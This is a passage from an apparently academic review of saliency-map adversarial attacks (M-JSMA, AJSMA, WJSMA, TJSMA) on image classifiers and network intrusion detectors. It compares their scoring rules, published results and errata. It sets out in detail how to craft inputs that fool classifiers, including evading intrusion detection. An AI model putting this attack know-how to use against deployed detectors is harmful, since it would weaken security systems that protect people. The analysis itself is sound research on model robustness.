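M-JSMA changes both components of a pair in the same direction, so it cannot brighten one pixel and darken another in the same step. Suppose that in a two-class classifier, the slope of the true class's probability is −0.04 for component $p$, +0.04 for $q$, and no larger than 0.005 in size for every other component. The best two changes would be to brighten $p$ and darken $q$, which would lower that probability at a predicted rate of 0.08. But M-JSMA adds the two slopes, gets 0 and gives the pair no score. It has to brighten $p$ together with a component that has a small slope, for a predicted rate of at most 0.045, and then darken $q$ together with another such component. If both $p$ and $q$ must change to flip the prediction, the attack alters four components instead of two.

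In any one step, the best same-direction pair achieves at least half the predicted effect of the best mixed pair, provided the stronger component of the mixed pair can be paired with a same-direction component that does no harm. The stronger component alone supplies at least half of the mixed pair's predicted effect. When scores use probabilities, changing one component at a time would avoid the problem, since components would no longer have to be paired to qualify.

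Another weakness of M-JSMA is that it does not stick to one wrong class. The next example has six black components in three pairs, $P$, $Q$ and $R$. The two components of each pair have equal effects, and combining components from different pairs never gives a higher score than the pair the attack picks. The logits start at 6 for $y$ and 0 for $a$ and $b$.

| Pair brightened | Change in $Z_y$ | Change in $Z_a$ | Change in $Z_b$ | Best logit score | Class with that score |
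|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | −1 | +4.2 | −2 | 12.6 | $a$ |
| $Q$ | −1 | −2 | +4 | 12 | $b$ |
| $R$ | −1 | +3.5 | −2 | 10.5 | $a$ |

M-JSMA with logits first brightens $P$, which brings $a$ to 4.2, compared with 5 for the true class. It then chooses $Q$ because $b$ now gives the best score, and this lowers $a$ to 2.2. The predicted class changes only after $R$, when six components have been altered. A targeted attack on $a$ chooses $P$ and then $R$, so it needs to alter only four components.

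The probability version avoids this mistake. After the first step, $b$ has a probability of less than 0.1%, so its scores are tiny and the attack continues with $R$, although the algorithm does not require it to stay with one class.

Black pixels cause a different problem. A derivative gives the effect of darkening a pixel even when the pixel is already at 0. M-JSMA's search domain starts with every pixel, so the attack can select two black pixels for darkening. Clipping leaves them at 0, and the removal rule then takes both out of the domain because they are at 0. The attack has used a step without changing the image, and it can no longer brighten those pixels if that would help later.

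This matters for digits, where the background is black. A black pixel beside the stroke of a 1 may well have a positive slope for the true class, since brightening it would thicken the stroke. That slope gives M-JSMA a reason to darken the pixel, but the pixel is already black, so the step would be wasted. Wasted steps do not add to an L0 distance measured on the final image, but they count towards any cap on steps and make the number of steps a poor guide to the number of altered pixels. Wiyatno and Xu set no cap, so in their tests a wasted step could not by itself turn a success into a failure.

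The same limit may help explain why darkening did so poorly in the 2015 tests, since the search could spend steps on pixels that were already black. Papernot and colleagues suggest another reason: removing pixels leaves the network with less information from which to recognise a class.

Combey and colleagues found no available code for NT-JSMA or M-JSMA, so they wrote their own. In their pseudocode for a weighted version of M-JSMA, the search domain starts without any pixel already at its minimum or maximum value. This prevents wasted steps, but on an image of a digit it would also exclude the whole black background, including all the pixels that the attack could usefully brighten. They tested their maximal attacks on colour photographs of traffic signs, where exact zeros are probably less common. A better rule would exclude black pixels only from darkening and white pixels only from brightening.

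### AJSMA: a fixed target with either direction

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues developed adaptive JSMA (AJSMA), mainly to attack network intrusion detection systems. These classifiers label network traffic as benign or as a type of attack. Their inputs, called features, describe properties such as the protocol, the service and the number of files accessed. Many features are either 0 or 1. Changing the service means setting the old service's feature to 0 and the new one's to 1, which an attack that only raises features cannot do.

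AJSMA considers a feature $i$ for target class $t$ if

$$\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} < 0\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} > 0\right).$$

The first case raises the feature, and the second lowers it. AJSMA ranks the qualifying features by JSMA's score, changes the top one, and repeats until the classifier returns the target or the budget runs out. The last sum in the published formula has $f_t$ where it should have $f_j$. Taken literally, the formula would let AJSMA lower a feature only if the same derivative were both negative and positive, which is impossible. The accompanying text gives the intended rule, which is that the target's gradient and the sum of the other gradients must have opposite signs.

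On traffic data, AJSMA also keeps each input consistent with the network protocol. If it selects a service that runs only over TCP and the traffic uses UDP, it switches the protocol to TCP and sets all features that do not apply to TCP to 0. These extra changes count towards the L0 distance. Images have no such constraints. According to Sheatsley and colleagues, AJSMA differs from JSMA on images only in its choice of direction.

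AJSMA and M-JSMA both accept either sign of $\alpha$, but AJSMA scores only the target class, so its steps cannot switch between wrong classes. AJSMA also sets each feature's direction separately, which removes the same-direction limit, but it no longer searches over pairs. With logits, a component with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = +1$ fails in both directions, because brightening it would raise the sum of the other logits and darkening it would lower the target logit. AJSMA with logits would therefore get stuck on the small classifier that showed why JSMA needs pairs, just as the single-component search did. With probabilities, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ always have opposite signs unless both are 0, so the rule excludes almost nothing and AJSMA picks the feature with the steepest slope for the target, whether positive or negative.

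*Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the 2022 journal version by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, reports results on two network traffic datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers split the training data into five parts and trained one neural network on each part. The success column gives the range across the five networks. The last column averages the published rates at which successful examples also fooled the other four networks.

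| Data | Test accuracy of the networks | AJSMA success | Average transfer to the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (traffic) | 77% | 99–100% | 68% |
| UNSW-NB15 (traffic) | 75% | 100% | 79% |
| MNIST (digits) | 98% | 99–100% | 21% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 82% | 94–99% | 1.5% |

Sheatsley and colleagues link the poor transfer on images to the stopping rule. AJSMA stops as soon as the attacked network predicts the target class, so its examples lie just across that network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie elsewhere.

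On one NSL-KDD network, AJSMA attacked 3,884 inputs and changed an average of 4.18 of the 123 features. It succeeded on at least 99% of inputs from each of the four attack types. The 2022 table shows 3.99% for one type, but this is evidently a misprint for type 3 at 99%, since the 2020 table lists the types by number.

In another experiment on NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues restricted which of the data's 41 original features the attacker could change. They ran AJSMA on 317 inputs with 55,723 sets of blocked features, more than 17 million attempts in total. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five random features.

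It is hard to tell from these results how much moving pixels both ways helps. Sheatsley and colleagues state that it "directly improved" JSMA's success rate, but their results tables do not include one-way JSMA, so the size of the gain is unknown. AJSMA's 99–100% on MNIST is higher than the 97.10% that Papernot and colleagues reported for JSMA in 2015, but the figures are not directly comparable because the 2015 figure covers all nine wrong digits for each image, whereas the AJSMA tests used a single target class. For MNIST, that class appears to have been the digit 0, one of the easiest targets in the 2015 experiments.

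## Whether non-targeted and maximal attacks change fewer pixels

Two publications by the attacks' designers reach opposite conclusions about whether NT-JSMA and M-JSMA change fewer pixels than JSMA. One might expect the new attacks to change fewer because they can succeed with any wrong class. The 2018 note by Wiyatno and Xu and the 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues give identical results for the new attacks but very different ones for JSMA.

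### The 2018 results

Wiyatno and Xu trained classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 99.53%, 92.38% and 84.53%. They attacked every correctly classified test image with no limit on steps, and for JSMA they counted only the easiest target. In the main comparison, all the attacks used gradients of the probabilities and set each chosen component to 0 or 1.

The table shows the mean L0 distance in components. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images, so failures barely affect the averages.

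| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| JSMA, darkening | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| NT-JSMA, brightening | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| NT-JSMA, darkening | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| M-JSMA | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

NT-JSMA changed more components than JSMA in all six comparisons that used the same direction, by 0.7 to 3.0 components, or at most one and a half steps. M-JSMA needed one step fewer than brightening JSMA on MNIST and about one step more on the other two datasets. Wiyatno and Xu therefore described M-JSMA as similar to JSMA in the number of changes and NT-JSMA as slightly less efficient.

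### A different baseline in 2019

The 2019 review repeats the NT-JSMA and M-JSMA results to the last digit, so they almost certainly come from the same runs on the same classifiers. But its figures for brightening JSMA are two to more than five times as high as the earlier ones.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening, 2018 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| JSMA, brightening, 2019 | 34.8 | 93.1 | 34.7 |
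| M-JSMA, both years | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| M-JSMA compared with JSMA in 2018 | −12% | +10% | +16% |
| M-JSMA compared with JSMA in 2019 | −57% | −80% | −50% |

With the new baseline, Wiyatno and colleagues conclude that NT-JSMA is much faster than the fastest targeted attacks and that M-JSMA is even faster. The review does not mention the earlier figures. It states the same rule as the 2018 note, which is to count only the target class that took the fewest steps. If the classifiers and the attack were the same, that rule could not have produced both 16.9 and 34.8.

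One possible explanation is that the 2019 figures average over several target classes. Suppose the nine wrong classes for an image need 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 44, 52 and 60 changes. The same nine runs then give a figure of 16 if only the easiest target is counted, or about 35 if all nine are averaged.

The review converts 34.8 components to 4.4% of an MNIST image and treats this as confirmation of the 2015 results. But the 2015 average covered all nine targets, including the digits that were hardest to reach, so an average over only the easiest targets should be much lower.

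Carlini and Wagner's tests give mixed evidence. On MNIST, their probability version of JSMA needed 17 changes for the easiest target and 45 for a random one, so the 2018 figure of 16.9 looks like an easiest-target result. On CIFAR-10, their easiest-target average was 25, about halfway between the 2018 and 2019 figures. Their classifier was only 80% accurate, however, and they note that an image it already gets wrong needs no changes in the easiest case. If their average includes those zeros, the average for correctly classified images is about 31, closer to the 2019 figure. Averaging over targets is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference between the 2018 and 2019 figures, but an error in the 2018 runs or a change in the attack code could also account for it.

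Whether the new attacks change fewer components depends on the baseline. If the 2019 figures are averages over targets, the baseline attack had to reach a particular class, while the new attacks could stop at any wrong class. The large gap would then mostly show that a particular class is harder to reach. If the figures really are for the easiest target, the new attacks change far fewer components than an attacker would by running the targeted attack on every target and keeping the best result.

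### A second set of classifiers

The 2018 comparison of probabilities and logits used newly trained classifiers, distilled at temperature 1, and showed the same pattern as the first 2018 test. With probabilities, M-JSMA changed fewer components than brightening JSMA on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more on Fashion-MNIST (18.8 against 17.5) and CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). Chance differences between classifiers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the runs probably used the same code, so any error in it would affect both.

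On CIFAR-10, M-JSMA also needed slightly more changes than the version of NT-JSMA that brightens pixels, 19.1 against 18.6, even though it considers every step available to NT-JSMA. Having more options at each step does not guarantee fewer changes overall, because choosing the best-scoring pixel pair now may leave worse options later.

M-JSMA's score also doesn't account for how far a component can move. Suppose four components have the value 0.2, and the true class's probability has a slope of +0.05 with respect to two of them and −0.04 with respect to the other two. M-JSMA would darken the first two because their slopes are steeper, but they can fall by only 0.2 each, for a predicted drop of 0.02 in the probability. Brightening the other two would move each by 0.8, for a predicted drop of 0.064.

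### The size of each change

The L0 distance does not measure how far each component moves, so Wiyatno and Xu also report the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their third measure is the entropy of the classifier's output on the altered image, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more classes. The table gives the 2018 averages, with L2 first and entropy second.

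| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening | 3.26 / 0.58 | 3.17 / 0.98 | 2.24 / 1.10 |
| JSMA, darkening | 3.30 / 0.62 | 2.89 / 0.90 | 1.59 / 1.05 |
| NT-JSMA, brightening | 3.35 / 0.64 | 3.27 / 1.03 | 2.36 / 1.16 |
| NT-JSMA, darkening | 3.44 / 0.70 | 2.99 / 0.98 | 1.68 / 1.12 |
| M-JSMA | 3.04 / 0.62 | 3.42 / 1.02 | 2.16 / 1.12 |

Brightening gave the lower L0 distance on all three datasets, while darkening gave the lower L2 distance on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu attribute the L2 result to the dark backgrounds of most images. A component with value $v$ can rise by at most $1-v$ and fall by at most $v$, so most components in a dark image have more room to rise than to fall. Each brightening step can therefore have a larger effect, and the attack needs fewer steps, but each step also adds more to the L2 distance.

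Suppose all components have equally steep slopes, and an attack succeeds after brightening 16 of them by 1, which gives an L2 distance of 4. If darkening can move each component by only 0.5, the attack needs 32 changes for the same total effect. This doubles the L0 distance but reduces the L2 distance by about 29%, to about 2.8.

Dividing the mean L2 distance by the square root of the mean L0 distance roughly estimates the typical size of each change. For JSMA on Fashion-MNIST, this estimate is 0.77 when brightening and 0.52 when darkening. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs do not have Fashion-MNIST's black background, the figures are 0.58 and 0.39.

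On MNIST, the two sizes are almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.77, probably because the strokes are nearly white and can be darkened a lot. Darkening therefore had no L2 advantage there. Its L0 disadvantage on MNIST may also depend on the classifier, since darkening JSMA needed fewer changes than brightening JSMA (16.9 versus 17.9) on the classifiers distilled at temperature 1.

M-JSMA had the lowest L2 distance on MNIST but the highest on Fashion-MNIST. Its entropy was never the lowest. In the 2018 results, JSMA had lower entropy than NT-JSMA whenever both moved pixels in the same direction, so the classifier was more certain of its wrong answer. This is possibly because JSMA raises the probability of one class, while NT-JSMA only lowers that of the true class and can leave the remaining probability spread over several others.

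These comparisons also reverse with the 2019 baseline. Brightening JSMA has L2 distances of 4.32, 6.12 and 3.01 and entropies of 0.90, 1.22 and 1.27, all worse than those of NT-JSMA and M-JSMA. Wiyatno and colleagues conclude that the new attacks produce better adversarial examples by both measures, but in their own results darkening JSMA has a slightly lower L2 distance on CIFAR-10 than M-JSMA (2.13 against 2.16).

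### Smaller steps

Fully saturating pixels leaves conspicuous specks. Wiyatno and Xu observed informally that digits altered in smaller steps looked more like the originals, and they repeated the comparison with a step of 0.1 and a maximum change of 0.5 per pixel. The table shows the mean L0 distance, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
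| JSMA, brightening | 41.6 (100%) | 30.4 (99.9%) | 23.6 (100%) |
| JSMA, darkening | 44.7 (80.3%) | 48.5 (99.2%) | 22.8 (100%) |
| NT-JSMA, brightening | 36.5 (99.9%) | 32.5 (99.5%) | 26.3 (99.3%) |
| NT-JSMA, darkening | 34.6 (54.2%) | 48.6 (94.5%) | 24.9 (96.2%) |
| M-JSMA | 31.5 (98.2%) | 30.3 (99.5%) | 23.3 (98.4%) |

All the attacks changed more components than with full steps, but their L2 distances were lower. For brightening JSMA, L2 fell from 3.26 to 1.95 on MNIST and from 3.17 to 0.61 on Fashion-MNIST. M-JSMA had the lowest L2 distance on every dataset, at 1.71, 0.60 and 0.54, although it was only 0.01 below brightening JSMA on Fashion-MNIST.

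M-JSMA's L0 advantage over brightening JSMA on MNIST grew from 2 components to 10. Changing pixels in both directions may matter more when each pixel can move only halfway, because the attack can both dim the stroke and brighten the background. On the other two datasets, M-JSMA's advantage over brightening JSMA was 0.1 and 0.3 components, and on CIFAR-10 darkening JSMA needed fewer changes than M-JSMA.

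If the averages exclude failed attacks, M-JSMA's lead is less certain on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. M-JSMA failed on 1.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, while brightening JSMA failed on almost none. Its lead of 0.3 components would disappear if the missing images had needed about 42 components each, less than twice its average. On MNIST, the missing images would have had to need about 590 of the 784 components each, so leaving out hard images does not explain the lead there.

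JSMA also had nine chances to succeed on each image, one for each wrong class, while the new attacks had one. This may partly explain why darkening JSMA succeeded on 80.3% of MNIST images and darkening NT-JSMA on only 54.2%. Both attacks can change little in a digit image, because the background is already black and the limit of 0.5 prevents them from erasing a white stroke.

### One run in place of eighteen

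An attacker does not know in advance which target class will be easiest, so matching the 2018 baseline requires running JSMA against all nine wrong classes. Trying both directions doubles this to 18 runs. M-JSMA covers all these options in one run. On the traffic sign data, which has 43 classes, it would replace 84 runs.

Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as more efficient, but often less accurate, than running a targeted attack for every class and keeping the closest result. The 2018 results for NT-JSMA fit that description. On MNIST, M-JSMA does better than brightening JSMA with its easiest target, but a full comparison would use the best of all 18 JSMA runs for each image. The average of those best runs could be no higher than 16.9 and might be lower than M-JSMA's 14.9, but neither publication reports it. In a later traffic sign test by Combey and colleagues, M-JSMA changed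 slightly fewer components than NT-JSMA, but the test did not include targeted JSMA.

The 2018 results therefore support using M-JSMA to avoid searching over targets and directions, but they do not show that it generally changes fewer pixels than that search would.

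## Weighting the score by class probabilities and room to change

Combey and colleagues introduced Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) and Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) in 2020. Both keep JSMA's target class and greedy loop and change only the score. WJSMA multiplies each competing class's logit gradient by that class's current probability. TJSMA does the same and also multiplies every gradient by how far the input component can still move.

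The weights address a weakness of the logit score, which counts a fall in any competing class equally. Combey and colleagues describe an image to which a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for the rest. An attacker targeting class 2 gains nothing by pushing down classes already at 0, and very little by pushing down class 3, which can lose at most 0.01. Class 1 can lose up to 0.5, so its gradient should get the most weight.

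### The slope of the target's log-probability

The same weights follow from a short calculation. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula turns the target's probability into a difference:

$$\log F_t(x) = Z_t(x) - \log \sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to a component $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{Z_j}\,\partial Z_j/\partial x_i}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}} = \sum_j F_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i},$$

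which is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities. Subtracting it from the target's own slope and collecting the two terms that contain $Z_t$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} \;-\; \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

The logarithm is increasing, so a component that raises $\log F_t$ also raises $F_t$. The slope is large when brightening the component raises the target's logit quickly, and when it lowers the logits of the competing classes, with each class weighted by its probability.

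### The weighted score

Combey and colleagues turn the two parts into the two factors of a JSMA score:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta^W_i = \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

$$S^W(i) = \begin{cases} \alpha_i \, |\beta^W_i| & \text{if } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta^W_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the same as in JSMA, and $\beta^W$ differs from JSMA's $\beta$ only by the weights $F_k$. For a pair $(p,q)$, the attack adds the effects of the two features, $\alpha_{pq} = \alpha_p + \alpha_q$ and $\beta^W_{pq} = \beta^W_p + \beta^W_q$, then applies the same conditions to these sums and multiplies them. It recalculates the probabilities at every step, so the weights change as the image changes.

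If $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta^W$ is negative, both contribute positively to the derivative of $\log F_t$. A small increase in any qualifying component or pair therefore raises the target's probability. Combey and colleagues point out that JSMA's conditions on unweighted logits do not guarantee this.

Weighting also makes some components usable on their own. On the small three-class classifier where a single-component search with logits got stuck, component $p$ was rejected because it raised the third class's logit by 2 and lowered the true class's by only 1. With weighting, that rise adds only 0.005 to $\beta^W$ because the third class starts with a probability of about 0.2%, while the true class contributes −0.99. Component $p$ now scores 2.96 and $q$ scores 2.98. The search brightens $q$ first, $p$ still qualifies, and the classifier predicts the target class after two steps.

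Combey and colleagues define single-component and pair versions of WJSMA. They found that the pair version gave better results, although each step takes more computation. The weighted conditions still exclude many components that could help, such as one that raises the target's logit by 3 and the true class's by 1.

The published pseudocode for the pair version searches over a set of pairs and, after each step, removes only the pair that the attack has just changed. Taken literally, this would leave a saturated pixel available with a different partner. Combey and colleagues adapted their programs from the CleverHans code, which removes both components of the pair from the search, so the problem is probably only in the pseudocode.

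### Three pixels that the two scores rank differently

Three hypothetical pixels illustrate the effect of the weights in the case with probabilities 0.5, 0.49, 0.01, 0 and 0, where the target is class 2. (Softmax never gives exactly 0, so the last two values stand for probabilities too small to matter.) The second column lists the slopes of the five logits with respect to each pixel.

| Pixel | Slopes of $Z_1$ to $Z_5$ | $\beta$ | JSMA score | $\beta^W$ | WJSMA score | Slope of $\log F_2$ |
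|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | −1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| $q$ | 0.5, 1, 0, −3, −3 | −5.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 |
| $r$ | 2, 1, 0, −3, −3 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.49 |

All three pixels raise the target's logit at the same rate, so the scores differ only because of the other classes. JSMA ranks $q$ first and $p$ last. The high scores of $q$ and $r$ come from classes 4 and 5, whose logits fall steeply even though their probabilities are already almost 0.

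JSMA fails most clearly on pixel $r$, which meets both of its conditions and scores four times as high as $p$. Brightening $r$ lowers the target's probability, because class 1 gains twice as fast as class 2. WJSMA rejects $r$ and selects $p$, which has the steepest slope.

WJSMA also rejects $q$, even though $q$ would raise the target's probability, because the method's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for $F_t$ to rise. Searching over pairs of pixels makes $q$ eligible again.

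| Pair | JSMA score | WJSMA score | Slope of $\log F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 13 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| $p$ and $r$ | 10 | 0 | 0.52 |
| $q$ and $r$ | 19 | 0 | −0.23 |

Even when JSMA searches over pairs of pixels, it picks $q$ and $r$, the only one of the three pairs that lowers the target's probability. If the logits are linear and the pixels start at 0, fully brightening $q$ and $r$ reduces that probability from 49% to 37%, while brightening WJSMA's choice, $p$ and $q$, raises it to 92%.

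The example exaggerates the difference because it has only five classes and gives two of them steep slopes that don't affect the prediction. With more classes, however, JSMA adds up more derivatives of this kind.

### When the classifier is confident

Most attacks start from an image that the classifier recognises with high confidence. Then $F_y$ is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, and

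$$\beta^W_i \approx \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i}, \qquad S^W(i) \approx \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The weighted score ranks pixels almost entirely by how much they raise the target's logit and lower the true class's logit. With ten classes, JSMA's unweighted $\beta$ gives the true class the same weight as each of the other eight non-target classes.

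How close the approximation is depends on the classifier. In the sample MNIST outputs that Papernot and colleagues printed in 2015, the correct digit has a probability of 0.99 and every other digit less than one in a million, so the other digits have practically no influence on $\beta^W$. The networks that Combey and colleagues attacked may have had less extreme outputs. Their code, *probabilistic jsma*, by default trains classifiers with label smoothing of 0.1, which replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. With ten classes, a well-fitted network then gives the true class about 0.9 and each of the others about 0.01. The 2020 paper does not mention label smoothing, and some of its training settings differ from the code's defaults, so it is uncertain whether the published networks used it.

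Even with smoothing, the true class dominates. Suppose the true class has probability 0.91 and each of the nine others, including the target, has 0.01. The next table compares two components that both raise the target's logit by 1.

| Change in $Z_y$ | Change in each of the eight remaining logits | JSMA score | WJSMA score | Slope of $\log F_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5 | 0 (rejected) | 0.87 | 1.86 |
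| 0 | −1 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.07 |

JSMA rejects the component that lowers the true class, because the small rises in eight unlikely classes add up to 4, and gives a high score to the component that leaves the true class unchanged. WJSMA ranks the two components in the opposite order, which is the same order as the slope of $\log F_t$ gives, although the WJSMA scores differ by a factor of 11 and the slopes by a factor of only 1.7.

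The weights change as the attack proceeds, an adjustment that JSMA does not make. If the true class falls to 30% and a third class rises to 60%, the third class becomes the main term in $\beta^W$, and the attack starts to push its probability down.

Weighting by current probabilities can favor the wrong component when each step is large, because a class with almost no probability can gain a lot in one step. Suppose the logits are 8 for the true class, 5 for the target and 0 for a third class, and fully brightening a component changes them by −1, +4 and +12. The third class has a probability of about 0.03%, so its rise barely affects $\beta^W$, and the component scores 3.8. After the step the logits are 7, 9 and 12, so the model predicts the third class. JSMA would have rejected the component, because its unweighted $\beta$ is +11. WJSMA can correct the mistake only in later steps, when the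 third class has a large weight, and each correction changes more pixels.

### From a sum to a product

The calculation behind the weights ends with a sum of two parts, but the WJSMA score multiplies them. Combey and colleagues present raising the first part and lowering the second as one way to maximise the derivative. They do not explain why multiplying the parts would work better than adding them.

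Ranking components directly by the slope of $\log F_t$ would be at least as well justified. This slope is the slope of $F_t$ divided by $F_t$, and since $F_t$ is the same for every component at a given step, both slopes rank components in the same order. JSMA's probability score also gives this order wherever the slope of $F_t$ is positive, because there the score is the square of that slope. The log-softmax argument therefore leads to JSMA+F.

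To compare the two rankings, let $u$ be the slope of the target's logit and let $v$ be the rate at which the competing logits fall, averaged with the weights $F_k/(1-F_t)$, which sum to 1. In these terms,

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1-F_t)(u+v), \qquad S^W(i) = (1-F_t)\,u\,v \quad \text{if } u, v > 0.$$

The factor $1-F_t$ is the same for all components, so JSMA+F ranks them by $u+v$ and WJSMA ranks them by $uv$. For a given sum, the product is largest when $u$ and $v$ are equal, so WJSMA favours components that raise the target and lower its competitors at similar rates.

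| Component | $u$ | $v$ | $u+v$ | $uv$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| $n$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

JSMA+F picks $m$, while the single-component version of WJSMA picks $n$. Suppose the logits are linear, each component can move from 0 to 1, and the true class is the target's only serious competitor, with a logit 4.2 higher. Brightening $m$ alone then changes the prediction, but brightening $n$ alone leaves the target's logit 0.2 below the true class's, so WJSMA needs a second change.

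In a real network, the preference for balanced components might still help, because derivatives predict the effect of a full-size change poorly and components that affect both classes at once could be more reliable. Comparing the two scores on the same classifiers could test this guess.

The targeted tests in the 2020 paper do not include that comparison. They compare WJSMA and TJSMA with the CleverHans version of JSMA, which most likely uses logits, and with a slower attack by Carlini and Wagner. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that versions using probabilities had performed well in earlier work, but test them only in non-targeted attacks. In the accompanying code, the switch between logits and probabilities also works only for non-targeted attacks. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) re-tested WJSMA in *FastJSMA*, but against a non-targeted version of JSMA. Any gain over the logit baseline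 may therefore come entirely from the probability weights, which JSMA+F already has, rather than from the product.

There is some informal evidence that ranking features by one slope can work. In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, a discussion thread about the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the user HIT1180300227 noticed that the library ranks features by the target's gradient alone. The attack still reduced the accuracy of this user's network intrusion detector from 90% to 20%. This ranking is the same as JSMA+F if the detector outputs probabilities, but it leaves out the competing classes altogether if the detector outputs logits. It is unclear from the thread which case applies, and the thread includes no run with the full score.

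WJSMA has one practical advantage over JSMA+F, whose scores can round to zero on distilled networks because they contain the square of the target's tiny probability. WJSMA never multiplies by $F_t$, and its largest weight is usually the true class's probability, which is close to 1 in these cases. But an attacker can also avoid the rounding problem by calculating the slope of $\log F_t$ from the logit gradients. When the true class holds practically all the probability, that slope is the target's logit slope minus the true class's, and both are of ordinary size.

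The sum also makes the search easier, because the best pair is the two components with the highest individual scores. WJSMA multiplies after adding, so it has to compare pairs, as JSMA with logits does. In the table above, $m$ has the larger $u$ and $n$ has the larger $v$, and how much a third component helps depends on whether it is paired with $m$ or $n$.

### A slope that all the logits share

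Adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can greatly change JSMA's logit score. The weighted score reduces this problem without removing it. If the added function has slope $g$ with respect to a component, then

$$\alpha' = \alpha + g, \qquad \beta^{W\prime} = \beta^W + (1 - F_t)\,g,$$

because the weights of the competing classes sum to $1 - F_t$. The shared slope therefore counts at most once in $\beta^W$, however many classes there are, compared with $K-1$ times in JSMA's $\beta$.

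The shared slope changes the product to $(u+g)(v-g)$ but leaves the sum $u+v$ unchanged. The table shows the effect on two components when $F_t$ is close to 0.

| Shared slope $g$ | Score if $u = 1$, $v = 1$ | Score if $u = 4$, $v = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| −0.2 | 0.96 | 2.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 (rejected) |

A shared slope of 0.2 or −0.2 lowers the balanced component's score by only 4%. JSMA rejected a similar component at one of these slopes and more than doubled its score at the other. The unbalanced component's score changes more, rising by a third or falling by more than a third. WJSMA rejects this component at a shared slope of 0.6, although the classifier's probabilities are identical in all four rows.

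The product can also be written as

$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}.$$

The first square gives the same ranking as JSMA+F and is unaffected by a slope $g$ shared by all the logits. The second square penalizes imbalance, and the shared slope changes it to $(u - v + 2g)^2$. The WJSMA score is therefore a term that gives the probability ranking, minus a penalty that depends partly on $g$, which the softmax cancels.

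WJSMA never accepts a component that would lower the target's probability, however large the shared slope is, because if $u+g$ and $v-g$ are both positive, their sum $u+v$ is positive too. The shared slope does affect which useful components the attack rejects and how it ranks the rest.

### The distance a component can still move

JSMA, WJSMA and M-JSMA all ignore how far a component can move. Raising a pixel from 0.9 to 1 adds as much to the L0 distance as raising one from 0 to 1, but if the slopes are equal, the expected effect is a tenth as large.

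TJSMA multiplies each gradient by the distance to the upper limit. With components between 0 and 1, its two factors are

$$\alpha^T_i = (1 - x_i)\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta^T_i = (1 - x_i)\sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i},$$

and the score is $\alpha^T|\beta^T|$ under the usual conditions. For a pair, each component has its own distance:

$$\alpha^T_{pq} = (1-x_p)\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_p} + (1-x_q)\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_q},$$

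with $\beta^T_{pq}$ built in the same way.

The Taylor version is named after the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and derivatives there. To first order, moving a component $x_i$ by $h$ changes the logit $Z_k$ by $h\,\partial Z_k/\partial x_i$. Saturating the component moves it by $1 - x_i$, so $(1-x_i)\,\partial Z_k/\partial x_i$ estimates the resulting change in the logit. The estimate is exact only if the logit is linear in that component.

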